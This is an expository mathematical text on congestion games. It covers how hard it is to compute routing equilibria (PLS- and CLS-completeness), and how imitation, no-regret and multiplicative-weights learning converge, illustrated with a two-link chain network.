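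The problem is local max-cut. Given a graph with a weight on each edge, the task is to divide the vertices into two groups so that moving any single vertex to the other group would not increase the total weight of the edges between the groups. Ackermann and colleagues make each vertex $v$ a player who can stay out or go in. Staying out costs half the total weight of the edges at $v$. A player who goes in uses one resource for each edge at $v$, and each resource costs nothing with one user and the edge's weight with two. The cost of being in is therefore the total weight of the player's edges to others who are in. This is no more than the cost of staying out exactly when at least half the weight at $v$ goes to players who are out, so the equilibria are the locally maximal cuts. For example, if three vertices are joined pairwise by edges of weight 1, staying out costs 1. If everybody is in,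 each player has a cost of 2, so one leaves. The other two then have a cost of 1 each and would not reduce it by leaving. The resulting cut, between one vertex and the other two, is the largest possible.

This game can be turned into a road network on a square grid whose one-way streets run right and down. Player $i$ starts at the left end of row $i$ and must reach the bottom of column $i$. Moving down has zero cost, while each step right in row $i$ has a cost of $i$ times a very large number, so the only sensible route through the grid is right along row $i$ to column $i$ and then straight down. The sensible routes of any two players meet at exactly one crossing, which is their shared resource. Each player also has a private road from start to destination, which represents staying out.

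Somebody may yet find a fast algorithm for PLS, which would make equilibria fast to compute, but the improvement process would still be slow in some games. Fabrikant and colleagues showed that some games have profiles from which every sequence of improvements to any equilibrium is exponentially long. They also showed that finding an equilibrium reachable from a given starting profile is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time.

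Ackermann and colleagues construct a long sequence of best replies that works as a binary counter. Each digit is a small group of players and resources whose costs are a fixed factor larger than those of the digit below. While a digit changes from 0 to 1, some players in its group briefly leave resources that belong to the lower digits. This lowers the costs of those resources, so the lower digits' players do best to return to them, which resets their digits to 0. With $N$ digits, the players count from 0 to $2^N-1$.

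### Games with quick solutions

The simplest games that converge quickly are those on parallel links, where each player uses a single resource. Ackermann and colleagues cite a proof by Samuel Ieong and others that these players reach an equilibrium after at most $n^2m$ best responses. They extend the result to games where each player's strategies are the bases of a matroid. This means that all of a player's strategies have the same number $r$ of resources, called the rank, and that for any two strategies, each resource in the first can be replaced with some resource from the second to give a permitted strategy. The spanning trees of a graph, viewed as sets of edges, are a standard example. Ackermann and colleagues show that players in these games reach an equilibrium after at most $n^2mr$ best responses, whatever the cost functions.

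To remove the large numbers, the proof sorts the costs of all the resources at all possible loads, which take at most $nm$ different values, and replaces each cost with its position in the sorted list. In a matroid, a best response breaks down into one-for-one exchanges, none of which raises the player's cost. Whether an exchange lowers the player's cost depends only on which of two costs is larger, and the positions preserve this order. So the potential computed from positions also falls with every best response, by at least 1, and it starts at no more than $n^2mr$.

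The two-link chain is a matroid game of this kind, because a path consists of one link from each stage and the player can exchange each link independently. With three players and $k$ stages, the bound is $18k^2$, or 16,200 best responses for the 30-stage chain. The 120 moves derived above are far fewer, but that figure depends on this chain's costs, while the matroid bound holds for any costs on the same links.

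The guarantee can fail after a change as small as giving a traveller the choice between a direct road and a detour of two roads in a row. The traveller now compares one delay with the sum of two, and the positions of the individual delays in a sorted list don't determine which is smaller. Ackermann and colleagues proved that if a strategy set is not a matroid after every strategy containing another has been removed, it allows an exchange of this kind. By choosing the delays and which players share which resources, they can build the binary counter from such exchanges, and two paths per player are enough for exponentially long sequences.

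The computation is also easy when all players share a source and a destination. Fabrikant and colleagues replace every edge with $n$ copies that each admit one player and cost $c_e(1),c_e(2),\dots,c_e(n)$. They send $n$ units through the network at the lowest total cost, a standard problem with fast algorithms. Since costs never fall with load, the solution fills each edge's lowest-cost copies first, so its total cost is the potential. In each stage of the chain, the upper edge's copies cost 1, 2 and 3, and the lower edge's copies cost 2.5 each. The three lowest costs are 1, 2 and 2.5, so two players take the upper edge and one takes the lower. Bilò and colleagues report that the method also works if the players share only the source or only the destination.

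When all players share the same source and destination, a computer that knows the network can find an equilibrium quickly, but players who take turns switching to their best paths may need exponentially many moves to reach one. Ackermann and colleagues show this by taking a game with different endpoints and a starting profile from which every sequence of best responses is exponentially long. They add edges from a new common source to each old source, and from each old destination to a new common destination. Each new edge has no delay for one player and a prohibitively long delay for two. If the players start on separate new edges, nobody ever wants to share one, so they go through the same exponentially long sequence as before.

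The flow method finds the lowest potential, although an equilibrium only requires that no player can do better by switching strategy alone. Aiming for the minimum is usually a mistake outside such special cases. Bilò and colleagues prove that when costs never fall with load, finding the minimum is NP-hard in general congestion games once a strategy may contain three resources, even if all players choose from the same strategies.

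### Approximate equilibria

Many of these difficulties disappear if players ignore small savings. Suppose no edge ever costs more than 1 and players move only to save more than $\varepsilon$. The potential is at most $nm$ at the start, so after at most $nm/\varepsilon$ moves nobody can save more than $\varepsilon$. With 100 players, 1,000 edges and a tolerance of 0.1, the bound is a million moves. The players still have to take turns and know what the other edges would cost them, which is information drivers usually don't have. A later section covers learners who need neither condition.

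This kind of tolerance is the same fixed amount for every player. It means little to a player whose whole journey costs less than $\varepsilon$, and most players in the binary counter are in that position because the costs span so many orders of magnitude. A relative standard might be fairer, such as requiring that no player can cut their own cost by more than, say, ten per cent.

The problem becomes hard again when the tolerance is relative. Alexander Skopalik and Berthold Vöcking proved in 2008 that in general congestion games, finding a profile in which no player can cut their cost by a given factor is PLS-complete for any factor computable in polynomial time. The players in Ackermann and colleagues' counter can likewise cut their costs by any chosen factor at every move and still need exponentially many moves.

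Steve Chien and Alistair Sinclair found an exception for games in which all players have the same strategies and one more user multiplies the cost of an edge by at most a fixed factor. If players in these games move only when they save at least a given fraction of their cost, they settle after a number of moves polynomial in the number of players. This is because a player with a high cost can copy the path of a player with a low cost, and the fixed factor limits how much the cost of that path rises. The potential therefore loses a substantial fraction of its value when the player with the most to gain moves. In the hard symmetric networks above, a second user raises the cost of an edge from zero to a prohibitive level, so the assumption of a fixed factor doesn't hold.

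A state whose potential is close to the minimum can still be far from an equilibrium, as Fabrikant and colleagues note. If a thousand players could each travel on a separate road with a delay of 1, one of them could have a delay of 10 while the potential is less than one per cent above its minimum.

Worst cases may also be rare. Giannakopoulos, Grosz and Melissourgos (2024), in *On the Smoothed Complexity of Combinatorial Local Search*, use smoothed analysis, in which an adversary chooses the game and small random noise is then added to its costs. A parameter $\phi$ limits how concentrated the noise may be. For example, if a cost is uniformly distributed over an interval of width 0.02, then $\phi=50$. With enough noise, the game is unlikely to contain any extremely small improvements, so the potential falls quickly.

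For a game with $k$ paths per player in which no switch changes more than $B$ edges, their proof limits the expected number of improvements to

$$3\,n^{B}\cdot n\,k(k-1)\cdot (mn)^2\cdot\phi$$

when the noise affects the cost of each edge at each load separately. In a network, they let players always switch to a shortest path and require that each player has at most $A$ paths that could ever be best replies, none longer than $B$ edges. The expected number of moves is then polynomial if $B$ is a constant and $A$ grows at most polynomially. Without noise, finding an equilibrium of such games remains PLS-complete even when both $A$ and $B$ are constants.

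The theorem explains why worst-case networks may be fragile, but its bound on the number of moves is large. With ten players, five paths each, 50 edges, $B=4$ and $\phi=50$, the formula gives 75 trillion moves. The game has only about ten million profiles, and no improvement sequence can visit one twice, so counting profiles gives a better bound. With 100 players, the formula gives about $7.5\times10^{20}$ moves, which is far below the number of profiles, about $10^{70}$. Long paths weaken the theorem again because $B$ is in the exponent, and a shortest route across the 10 by 10 grid has 20 edges.

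### Exact equilibria in mixed strategies

Mixed strategies might have offered a way around PLS. Many games have mixed equilibria as well as pure ones, so an algorithm that may return either kind has more possible answers. These mixed equilibria can differ from the pure ones in their potential. In the two-stage chain, the mixed equilibrium has an expected potential of 11.625, which is not a minimum because the pure equilibria have a potential of 11. But no player can change the expected potential by acting alone, because every path has the same expected cost.

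In September 2026, Anagnostides and colleagues settled how hard the wider problem is. Their answer involves the class CLS (continuous local search), which Constantinos Daskalakis and Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 2011 for problems of moving downhill on a continuous surface until no further descent is possible. John Fearnley, Paul Goldberg, Alexandros Hollender and Rahul Savani later proved that CLS contains exactly the problems that are in both PLS and PPAD. PPAD is the class of problems whose solutions exist for the same reason as fixed points of continuous functions, and finding a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary game is PPAD-complete. Finding an equilibrium of a congestion game is in PPAD because the equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, and in PLS because a potential has to stop falling. The problem is therefore in CLS, and the open question was whether it is among the hardest problems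 there.

Yakov Babichenko and Aviad Rubinstein proved in 2021 that it is for congestion games in general. Their construction needs interactions among five players at a time and strategies that do not correspond to paths, so it left open whether road networks are easier. Anagnostides and colleagues showed that they are not, even when the network has no cycles and the cost of each edge is proportional to its load.

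Their proof starts from a problem already known to be CLS-complete. The problem is to find a KKT point, named after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker, of a quadratic polynomial in several variables, each between 0 and 1. This is a point where the polynomial does not slope downward in any direction a single variable can move. For $z^2-z$, the only such point is $z=\tfrac12$. The potential of a game in which players interact in pairs has no squares, because it only multiplies probabilities of different players. So the proof has to remove the squares from the polynomial without changing the solutions.

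The obvious way to remove the squares is to use two copies $x$ and $y$ of each variable $z$ and replace $z^2$ with $xy$. If the copies agree at a solution, their common value solves the original problem, but they may not agree. For example, $2(z^2-z)$ becomes $2xy-x-y$, which has a KKT point at $x=1$, $y=0$, and neither value solves the original problem. Adding terms can't remove all such corner solutions, because a polynomial without squares reaches its minimum at a point where every variable is 0 or 1.

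Anagnostides and colleagues make the corners useful by adding a second problem, a local search on a fine grid over the range of the original variables. Solutions to this search also lead to KKT points of the original polynomial. They write each candidate solution as a string of zeros and ones, give each bit its own control variables and copies of the original variables, and combine everything in one polynomial without squares. At a KKT point of the combined polynomial, if some control variable lies strictly between 0 and 1, the terms that push its copies apart cancel, the copies agree, and their shared value is a KKT point of the original polynomial. If every control variable is 0 or 1, the bits describe a solution of the grid search, which leads to a KKT point of the original polynomial.

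The next step turns the polynomial into a game. Each variable becomes the probability that a player chooses the second of two actions, and each product of two variables becomes a payoff that two players share. An adaptation of Ackermann and colleagues' grid then turns this game into a road network. Each player has one path for each action, and every other path is worse than one of these two whatever the other players do. Where two players' paths meet, they share an edge whose cost reflects the payoff of that pair of actions.

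The grid also needs roads of fixed cost, which seem impossible when each road's cost must be proportional to its number of users. For $n$ original players, the proof adds $16n^3$ auxiliary players who have no other path to each such road, and scales down the cost per user so that one more player barely changes the road's cost.

This theorem concerns exact equilibria, which are hard to find because of the precision required. At the start of the chain of reductions, a sufficiently good approximate KKT point can be rounded to an exact one in polynomial time, but the necessary tolerance may be exponentially small. When it is, a method that needs $nm/\varepsilon$ moves takes exponentially many.

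### Many paths and hard searches

In the hard networks of Ackermann and colleagues and of Anagnostides and colleagues, each player whose choices matter has only two paths worth considering. The grids contain many more, but a player could rule those out in advance. Listing just two paths per player would solve all the memory and computing-time problems in the previous section, but finding an equilibrium would be just as hard. In the 30-stage chain, by contrast, each player has a billion paths, yet the players reach an equilibrium within 120 moves.

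| Game | Paths worth considering per player | Finding an exact equilibrium | Players improving in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-link chain, $k$ stages, 3 players | up to $2^k$ | easy | at most $4k$ moves |
| Common source and destination | can be exponential | easy for a computer with the map | exponentially many best responses from some starts |
| One-way grid with private roads | 2 | PLS-complete for pure equilibria | exponentially many best responses from some starts |
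| Grid with costs proportional to load | 2 for each original player | CLS-complete, pure or mixed | at most $nm/\varepsilon$ moves for a tolerance of $\varepsilon$, if no edge costs more than 1 |

The search is hard because of how players' choices depend on one another. In the grids, each pair of players can affect each other's decisions through a separate crossing, and the network's designer sets the strength of each effect independently. On the chain, by contrast, a player who changes links in one stage gives nobody a reason to change links in another. Storing path strategies more compactly can therefore save a learner memory and time in each round, but it cannot make an exact equilibrium of these grids easier to find.

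## What low regret guarantees when everyone learns at once

Three players on one stage of the two-link chain never settle if each day they simultaneously choose their best replies to the previous day's traffic. If all three start on the upper link, each has a delay of 3 and could have had 2.5 on the lower link, so all three switch. The upper link is then empty, and a player who took it alone would have a delay of 1, so all three switch back and the cycle repeats.

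Rosenthal's potential is guaranteed to fall only when players move one at a time. Here the first downward switch lowers it from 6 to 5.5, but the second raises it to 6 and the third to 7.5. This happens because each player expected to save 0.5 by switching, which only a player who moved alone would have done.

### Damping and imitation

One cure is damping, which means that players who could gain by switching do so only with some probability. Suppose each of the three players on the upper link goes down with probability $q$. The potential falls by 0.5 if one player goes, stays the same if two go and rises by 1.5 if all three go, so the expected change is

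$$-0.5\cdot 3q(1-q)^2+1.5\,q^3=1.5\,q\,(2q-1).$$

This is negative whenever $q$ is below one half. If $q=\tfrac12$, each player who would gain by switching tosses a coin to decide whether to switch, and the three still reach an equilibrium after 2.4 rounds on average.

When there are many players, having each one toss a coin to decide whether to switch doesn't stop the loads from swinging. With 300 players who each add a hundredth, the upper link's load would go from 3 to about 1.5, 2.25, 2.6 and 1.3, and would keep swinging around the equilibrium at 2.5. To prevent this, the probability of switching has to shrink as the possible improvement shrinks.

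Ackermann, Fischer and colleagues (2008), in *Concurrent Imitation Dynamics in Congestion Games*, analyse a rule of this kind for players with a common source and destination. In each round, every player picks another player at random and looks at that player's path. Let $C$ be the player's present cost and $C'$ the cost they would have on the other path if nobody else moved. If the saving is larger than a small threshold $\nu$, the player switches with probability

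$$\frac{\lambda}{d}\cdot\frac{C-C'}{C}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is a small constant, and $d$ limits how sharply costs react to load, so one per cent more load raises an edge's cost by at most about $d$ per cent. Without the division by $d$, players moving to a link with cost $x^d$ could overshoot the balanced load and raise the cost about $d$ times too far. The threshold $\nu$ is needed for nearly empty edges, where one or two chance arrivals can change the cost a lot.

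Under this rule, the expected potential falls in every round until nobody can save more than $\nu$ by copying someone else. The proof adds up the savings that the movers expect and shows that the error from moving together cancels at most half of them on average. (In the opening example, the three expected savings add up to 1.5 and the error is 3, which is why the potential rises by 1.5.) The players also balance their costs quickly. Apart from the allowance $\nu$, all but a fraction $\delta$ of them are within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the average cost after an expected number of rounds of order

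$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2\delta}\,\log\frac{\Phi(\text{start})}{\Phi_{\min}}.$$

The number of paths does not appear in this formula, but the formula omits a large constant. The proof requires $\lambda$ to be below about 1/6,000, so a player who could save a tenth of their cost would switch less than once in 60,000 comparisons.

Players who learn only by imitation cannot discover a path that nobody uses. If all 300 players are on the upper link, none of them sees the lower one, and they all keep a delay of 3 when 2.5 is available. Their delays are perfectly balanced because everyone has the average. On the 30-stage chain, 300 players use at most 300 of the billion paths, so imitation avoids the difficulty of a huge strategy set largely by ignoring most of it. The danger is smaller on parallel links that have no delay when empty. Ackermann, Fischer and colleagues show that if many players start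 at random on such links, a link is very unlikely to lose all its users.

Players can also explore by sometimes picking a random path instead of a random player. This eventually leads to a Nash equilibrium, but the number of paths matters again. Suppose three players on the 30-stage chain are at equilibrium in every stage except the first, where all three are on the upper link. Any of them could reduce their delay by 0.5 by switching to the lower link there, but every change in another stage would add 0.5. Each player therefore has only one better path among the $2^{30}$, and if all three draw a path at random in each round, the first improvement takes about 358 million rounds on average. The published bound on the convergence time does not contain the number of paths, but its derivation lets the switching probability grow in proportion to that number, which is impossible once the probability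 reaches one.

### Low regret without equilibrium

The imitation rule works if everyone follows it. Low regret is a weaker requirement, because each player may use any learning rule whose average regret goes to zero. Each player also has a reason to use such a rule whatever the others do. Low regret rules out the endless switching described above. Over two rounds, each of those players has a total delay of 5.5, compared with 4 for staying on the upper link, so their regret grows by an average of 0.75 per round.

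To see what vanishing regret implies, record how often each joint profile occurs in the first $T$ rounds. If a round is drawn at random from this record, a player's expected cost is at most $R_i(T)/T$ higher than the cost of any fixed path against the same record. When every player's average regret vanishes, the record therefore approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. These are the probability distributions $\sigma$ over joint profiles such that, for every player $i$ and every path $p_i'$,

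$$\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\sigma}\big[C_i(p_i,p_{-i})\big]\le \mathbb{E}_{p\sim\sigma}\big[C_i(p_i',p_{-i})\big].$$

We can imagine a coordinator who draws a profile from $\sigma$ and assigns each player a path. The distribution $\sigma$ is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player would gain by committing to one fixed path before seeing the assignment. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' assigned paths are independent.

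Many coarse correlated equilibria are not Nash equilibria. Suppose the three players on one stage of the chain repeat this cycle of five rounds:

| Round | On the lower link | Cost to A | Cost to B | Cost to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nobody | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | nobody | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | A | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | B | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 5 | C | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |

Each player's total cost is 12.5 per cycle. Always taking the lower link would also cost 12.5, and always taking the upper link would cost 13, so no player has any regret at the end of a cycle. Yet in the first two rounds, any player could lower their cost by 0.5 by switching alone to the lower link. The averaged strategies are not an equilibrium either. Each player takes the upper link four fifths of the time, and if they all did so independently, the upper link would cost 2.6 on average, which is more than the lower link.

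The definition of a no-regret rule allows this cycle. Each player could follow the cycle as long as the others do, and switch to a standard no-regret rule as soon as someone departs from it. Chen and Lu (2016) explain in *Generalized Mirror Descents in Congestion Games* that in general games, arbitrary no-regret play may lead only to this larger set of outcomes.

A stricter condition, no internal regret, leads to correlated equilibria, in which players would not gain by changing path even after learning their own assignment. The cycle also satisfies this condition. When a player is assigned the upper link, it has two users half the time and three the other half, so the player's average delay is 2.5, the same as on the lower link.

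### Most days near equilibrium

The cycle does produce regret when traffic is non-atomic. Suppose three units of divisible traffic follow it, with loads of 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 on the upper link. A single traveller adds nothing to the load, so the cost of always taking the upper link is 12 per cycle, compared with 12.5 for the average traveller.

In *Routing Without Regret*, Blum, Even-Dar and Ligett (2010) prove that low regret brings non-atomic traffic close to a Wardrop equilibrium in most rounds. They assume only one thing about the travellers' behaviour, that average regret is at most $\varepsilon$ by round $T$. Travellers may use different learning rules and need not know what the others do. The total traffic is 1, and the network has $m$ edges, with $K$ edges on its longest path. Each edge's cost lies between 0 and 1, never falls as load increases, and has slope at most $s$.

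We need a definition of closeness to equilibrium that allows for a few travellers on bad routes. Let the excess of a day's flow be the average travel time minus what the average would be if each traveller took the fastest path, with that day's traffic held fixed. The excess is zero at a Wardrop equilibrium. If it is at most $\varepsilon$, then at most a fraction $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of the traffic could save more than $\sqrt\varepsilon$ in travel time by switching paths.

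The proof has four steps.

1. Let $f_e^t$ be the load on edge $e$ on day $t$, and $\bar f_e$ its average over the $T$ days. Compare what travellers actually paid on the edge with what the average load would have paid at the same daily costs. The difference per day is

$$\varepsilon_e=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(c_e(f_e^t)-c_e(\bar f_e)\big)\big(f_e^t-\bar f_e\big).$$

No term is negative, because an edge never costs less when its load is higher.

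2. The average flow uses the same mix of paths every day, so it cannot cost less than the best fixed paths in hindsight. Low regret means that the actual flows cost at most $\varepsilon$ more than those paths. The differences $\varepsilon_e$ therefore add up to at most $\varepsilon$ over all edges.

3. Since no cost function is steeper than $s$, a large change in cost requires a large change in load, and the two together would make $\varepsilon_e$ large. More precisely, the average squared distance between the edge's daily cost and $c_e(\bar f_e)$ is at most $s\,\varepsilon_e$. So the daily costs hardly vary.

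4. If costs are nearly the same every day, the best fixed path in hindsight is also nearly the best path on most single days. Travellers do almost as well as that path on average, so most days' flows must be close to equilibrium.

The average flow then has an excess of at most $\varepsilon+2\sqrt{\varepsilon sK}$, or just $\varepsilon$ if all costs are linear. For single days, the theorem states that on all but a fraction $m(s\varepsilon)^{1/4}$ of the first $T$ days, the excess is at most

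$$\varepsilon+2\sqrt{\varepsilon sK}+2m^{3/4}(s\varepsilon)^{1/4}.$$

These bounds are polynomial in the size of the network, and the number of paths affects only the time it takes to reach low regret. But the fourth root makes the bound for single days very weak in practice. The 30-stage chain, rescaled to this model, has $m=60$ and $s=1$. For the bound to cover 90 per cent of days, the average regret must be below $8\times10^{-12}$, and the full-feedback formula for multiplicative weights guarantees that only after more than $10^{26}$ rounds. Blum and colleagues suspect that their polynomial factors can be improved.

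They show with two parallel links that some dependence on the slope is unavoidable. The first link has no delay up to a load of 1/3, where its delay jumps to 1. The second does the same at 2/3. At equilibrium the traffic splits exactly at these limits and nobody is delayed. Learners overshoot the limits, so each link has a delay of 1 on about half the days. Neither link is better in hindsight, so nobody has much regret. Yet on every such day at least a third of the traffic has a delay of 1 while the other link has none.

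The theorem also has to allow for bad days, because low-regret rules may occasionally try poor paths, and many travellers may do so on the same day. But no group of travellers keeps getting the bad routes. On most days, each traveller's average cost up to round $T$ is close to the cost of the best path on that day. For finitely many players, Blum and colleagues prove a result only about costs, and only for parallel links whose cost equals their load.

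### A convex potential and convergence of play

Krichene, Drighès and Bayen (2014), in *Learning Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games*, prove convergence of the average by a shorter argument, based on the non-atomic version of Rosenthal's potential:

$$V(f)=\sum_{e\in E}\int_0^{f_e}c_e(u)\,du.$$

This function is convex because costs never fall with load, and its minimum points are exactly the Wardrop equilibria. A convex function lies above its tangents, so for any equilibrium flow $f^*$,

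$$V(f^t)-V(f^*)\le\sum_{e\in E}c_e(f_e^t)\,(f_e^t-f_e^*).$$

The right-hand side is the travellers' cost on day $t$ minus the cost of the equilibrium flow under that day's costs. The equilibrium flow is a fixed mix of paths, so the sum of these differences over all days is at most the travellers' total regret. If average regret vanishes, the average potential therefore approaches its minimum. By convexity, the potential of the average flow is at most the average potential, so the average flow approaches equilibrium.

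On one stage of the chain with three units of traffic, the right-hand side is exactly $(x-2.5)^2$, where $x$ is the load on the upper link and 2.5 is its equilibrium load. If the average regret per traveller is 0.01, this squared distance is at most 0.03 on average, so the load is typically within about 0.17 of equilibrium.

The theorem uses weighted averages and applies the same weights to regret. The weights shrink towards zero over successive rounds, but their sum is infinite. Because early rounds have more weight, the average can be a poor guide to recent traffic. With weights $1/t$, for example, the first 750 rounds have as much weight as the rest of the first million. Krichene and colleagues also prove that the flow itself converges along a set of rounds whose share of the total weight tends to one.

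For the flow to converge in every late round, they add a condition on how players update. It refers to the replicator equation,

$$\frac{d\mu_p}{dt}=\mu_p\,\frac{\bar c-c_p}{\rho},$$

where $\mu_p$ is the share of travellers on path $p$, $c_p$ is the path's cost, $\bar c$ is the average cost for travellers with the same endpoints, and $\rho$ is an upper limit on path costs. This equation also describes travellers who meet in random pairs and copy the better path with a probability proportional to the difference in cost. Like the imitation rule, it can get stuck where a cheaper path has no users.

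The condition is that each round's change in the shares equals a small step along this equation plus an error. The step sizes are the weights, and the accumulated errors must vanish over time. The potential then converges to a single value, which may not be the minimum. If weighted regret also vanishes, the average potential converges to the minimum. Since the potential has the same limit as its average, it also converges to the minimum, and the flow itself converges to the set of equilibria.

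Multiplicative weights satisfies these requirements if its learning rate, which controls how strongly each day's costs change the probabilities, shrinks over time. The rates must sum to infinity, but their squares must have a finite sum, as with $1/t$. In a simulation with two groups of travellers, traffic oscillated at first and settled as the rates fell. The theorem does not cover a constant rate, which can lead to cycles or chaos, as the next section explains.

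The theorem assumes that travellers learn the cost of every path after each round and that they all use the same sequence of rates. The update condition applies to the traffic as a whole. It holds, for example, if all travellers with the same endpoints start from the same strategy and use the same rule. *Taming the Exponential Action Set* (2023) classifies the result as purely asymptotic, so it gives no estimate of how many rounds are needed. Progress may be very slow. With rates of $1/t$, the bound on average regret falls like $1/\log T$, so halving the bound requires squaring the number of rounds.

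### Predicting today's traffic

With a finite number of players, vanishing regret alone does not determine today's loads, which someone setting traffic lights needs to know. It limits each player's average delay, but today's profile may be the one from any round of a cycle like the one above.

For non-atomic traffic, the theorem of Blum and colleagues makes it reasonable to expect that today's traffic is close to equilibrium, because most days are once regret is low enough. But the exceptions can come very late, as Chen and Lu point out, and today may be one of them. The average-flow theorem of Krichene and colleagues is useful for estimating long-run loads, such as total wear on a road, if the weights suit that purpose. Their theorem on play itself covers today's traffic if learning has gone on long enough, but it gives the user no way to check that condition.

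Chen and Lu prove that in non-atomic games whose cost functions have bounded slopes, the actual flow quickly approaches an approximate Wardrop equilibrium, and they bound the time this takes. Their travellers use mirror descent, a family of rules that includes multiplicative weights and gradient descent, and may have different learning rates. Together, the travellers' updates amount to a descent on the convex potential, with different step sizes in different directions. This stronger guarantee requires every traveller to use a rule from the family and see the costs of all paths.

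For atomic players who see only the cost of their own path, Chen and Lu divide time into episodes. Each player keeps their mixed strategy fixed throughout an episode and takes each permitted path often enough to estimate its expected cost. The strategies then converge, although the limit can be far from equilibrium in some games. On the 30-stage chain, a single episode would last more than a billion rounds.

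## When multiplicative weights settle, cycle or become chaotic

Players who use multiplicative weights may settle at an equilibrium, swing between routes forever or move unpredictably. The outcome depends mostly on how strongly they react to each round's costs, and partly on which of two nearly identical formulas they use.

### Two versions of the rule

Let $p_\gamma$ be the probability that a player takes path $\gamma$, and let $C_\gamma$ be the expected cost of that path given the other players' current mixed strategies. After each round, the player multiplies $p_\gamma$ by $1-\varepsilon C_\gamma$ in the linear version and by $(1-\varepsilon)^{C_\gamma}$ in the exponential version, then rescales:

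$$p_\gamma\leftarrow p_\gamma\,\frac{1-\varepsilon C_\gamma}{1-\varepsilon \hat C}\qquad\text{or}\qquad p_\gamma\leftarrow \frac{p_\gamma\,(1-\varepsilon)^{C_\gamma}}{\sum_{\delta}p_\delta\,(1-\varepsilon)^{C_\delta}}.$$

Here $\hat C$ is the player's own expected cost, and $\varepsilon$ is the step size, or learning rate. The linear version works only if $\varepsilon$ times the highest possible path cost is below 1, because otherwise a factor could be zero or negative.

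Suppose each of the three players on one stage of the two-link chain takes the upper link with probability 0.5. The upper link then has an expected cost of 2, and the lower link costs 2.5. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the linear version raises the probability of the upper link to 0.516 and the exponential version raises it to 0.513. Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017) note in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* that most papers hardly distinguish the two, because both have the same regret guarantees. In both versions, the probabilities also stop changing at the same points, where all the paths a player uses have the same expected cost for that player.

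### Very small steps

When $\varepsilon$ is small, both versions change $p_\gamma$ by about $\varepsilon\,p_\gamma(\hat C-C_\gamma)$ per round. In the limit of ever smaller and more frequent steps, each player $i$ follows the replicator equation from the previous section, now with that player's own expected costs:

$$\frac{dp_{i,\gamma}}{dt}=p_{i,\gamma}\,(\hat C_i-C_{i,\gamma}).$$

Let $\Psi$ be the expected value of Rosenthal's potential when all players draw their paths independently. If a player shifts a little probability from one path to another, $\Psi$ changes by that amount times the difference in the two paths' costs. Adding up all such shifts gives

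$$\frac{d\Psi}{dt}=\sum_i\sum_\gamma C_{i,\gamma}\,p_{i,\gamma}(\hat C_i-C_{i,\gamma})=-\sum_i \mathrm{Var}_i(C),$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_i(C)$ is the variance of player $i$'s path cost when the path comes from $i$'s own mixed strategy. So the potential falls as long as anyone uses two paths with different costs, even though everyone is moving at once. In the example above, each player's variance is 1/16 and the potential falls at a rate of 3/16.

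Players could stop moving at a mixed equilibrium, such as the one where each takes the upper link with probability 3/4. But this equilibrium is unstable. For one stage, with $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ as the probabilities of taking the upper link, the expected potential is

$$\Psi=7.5-1.5\,(x_1+x_2+x_3)+x_1x_2+x_1x_3+x_2x_3.$$

If one player raises its probability from 0.75 to 0.85 and another lowers its probability from 0.75 to 0.65, $\Psi$ falls by 0.01. Small differences between players therefore grow until two players always take the upper link and the third always takes the lower. The players reach the mixed equilibrium if they all start with exactly the same probability.

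*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is typical. The expected potential is linear in each player's own probabilities, so it has no curvature when only one player moves, and its curvatures in perpendicular directions therefore add up to zero. Unless they are all zero, at least one is negative, and the potential falls in that direction. A mixed equilibrium is then a saddle point, like a mountain pass, and not a local minimum.

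Robert Kleinberg, Georgios Piliouras and Éva Tardos reached a similar conclusion in 2009, in *Multiplicative Updates Outperform Generic No-Regret Learning in Congestion Games*. They call a Nash equilibrium weakly stable if every player remains indifferent among the paths they use whenever one other player commits to a single path from their own mix. The mixed equilibrium of the chain is not weakly stable. If one player commits to the upper link, the expected cost of that link to each of the others rises to 2.75, and they prefer the lower link at 2.5. Every pure equilibrium is weakly stable, because no player is randomising.

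Kleinberg and his co-authors proved that with small enough steps, play converges to the weakly stable equilibria. A weakly stable equilibrium can be mixed, for example when a player has two private roads with equal delays and the choice between them doesn't affect anyone else. Such cases need exact coincidences between delays, so if the delays of each edge are drawn at random, the weakly stable equilibria are all pure with probability one.

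According to Palaiopanos and colleagues, the discrete version of this result covers randomised variants of the exponential rule, which converge to pure equilibria with high probability. Chen and Lu emphasise that the players' actual strategies converge, not just their averages. This is a much stronger guarantee than low regret, which by itself allows cycles like the five-round one in the previous section.

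### The linear version with larger steps

The proof above needs very small steps. Palaiopanos and colleagues prove that in the linear version, the expected potential falls in every round for any fixed step size that keeps the factors positive. This holds even if players use different step sizes and all update at the same time.

Their proof relies on an inequality that Leonard Baum and J. A. Eagon published in 1967. Take a polynomial with no negative coefficients, whose variables form groups of probabilities that each add up to one. Multiply every variable by the polynomial's partial derivative with respect to it, then rescale each group to add up to one again. The inequality states that the value of the polynomial rises unless none of the variables changed. (The Baum–Welch algorithm, a standard way of fitting hidden Markov models to data, works for the same reason.)

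To apply this to a congestion game, Palaiopanos and colleagues use a large constant minus $\Psi$ as the polynomial. They write the constant in terms of the players' probabilities, so that no coefficient is negative and the derivative with respect to $p_{i,\gamma}$ is $1/\varepsilon_i-C_{i,\gamma}$. The Baum–Eagon update is then

$$p_{i,\gamma}\leftarrow p_{i,\gamma}\,\frac{1/\varepsilon_i-C_{i,\gamma}}{1/\varepsilon_i-\hat C_i},$$

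which is the linear rule with the top and bottom divided by $\varepsilon_i$. The polynomial rises in every round, so the potential falls. The requirement that $\varepsilon_i$ times any path cost is below 1 ensures that the constant is large enough to keep all coefficients non-negative.

Players must therefore approach states that the rule leaves unchanged. If these states are isolated points and every path starts with positive probability, the limit is an exact Nash equilibrium. If it were not, some path whose probability tends to zero would have a lower delay than the player's average. The rule would then raise that path's probability in every late round, so it could not tend to zero.

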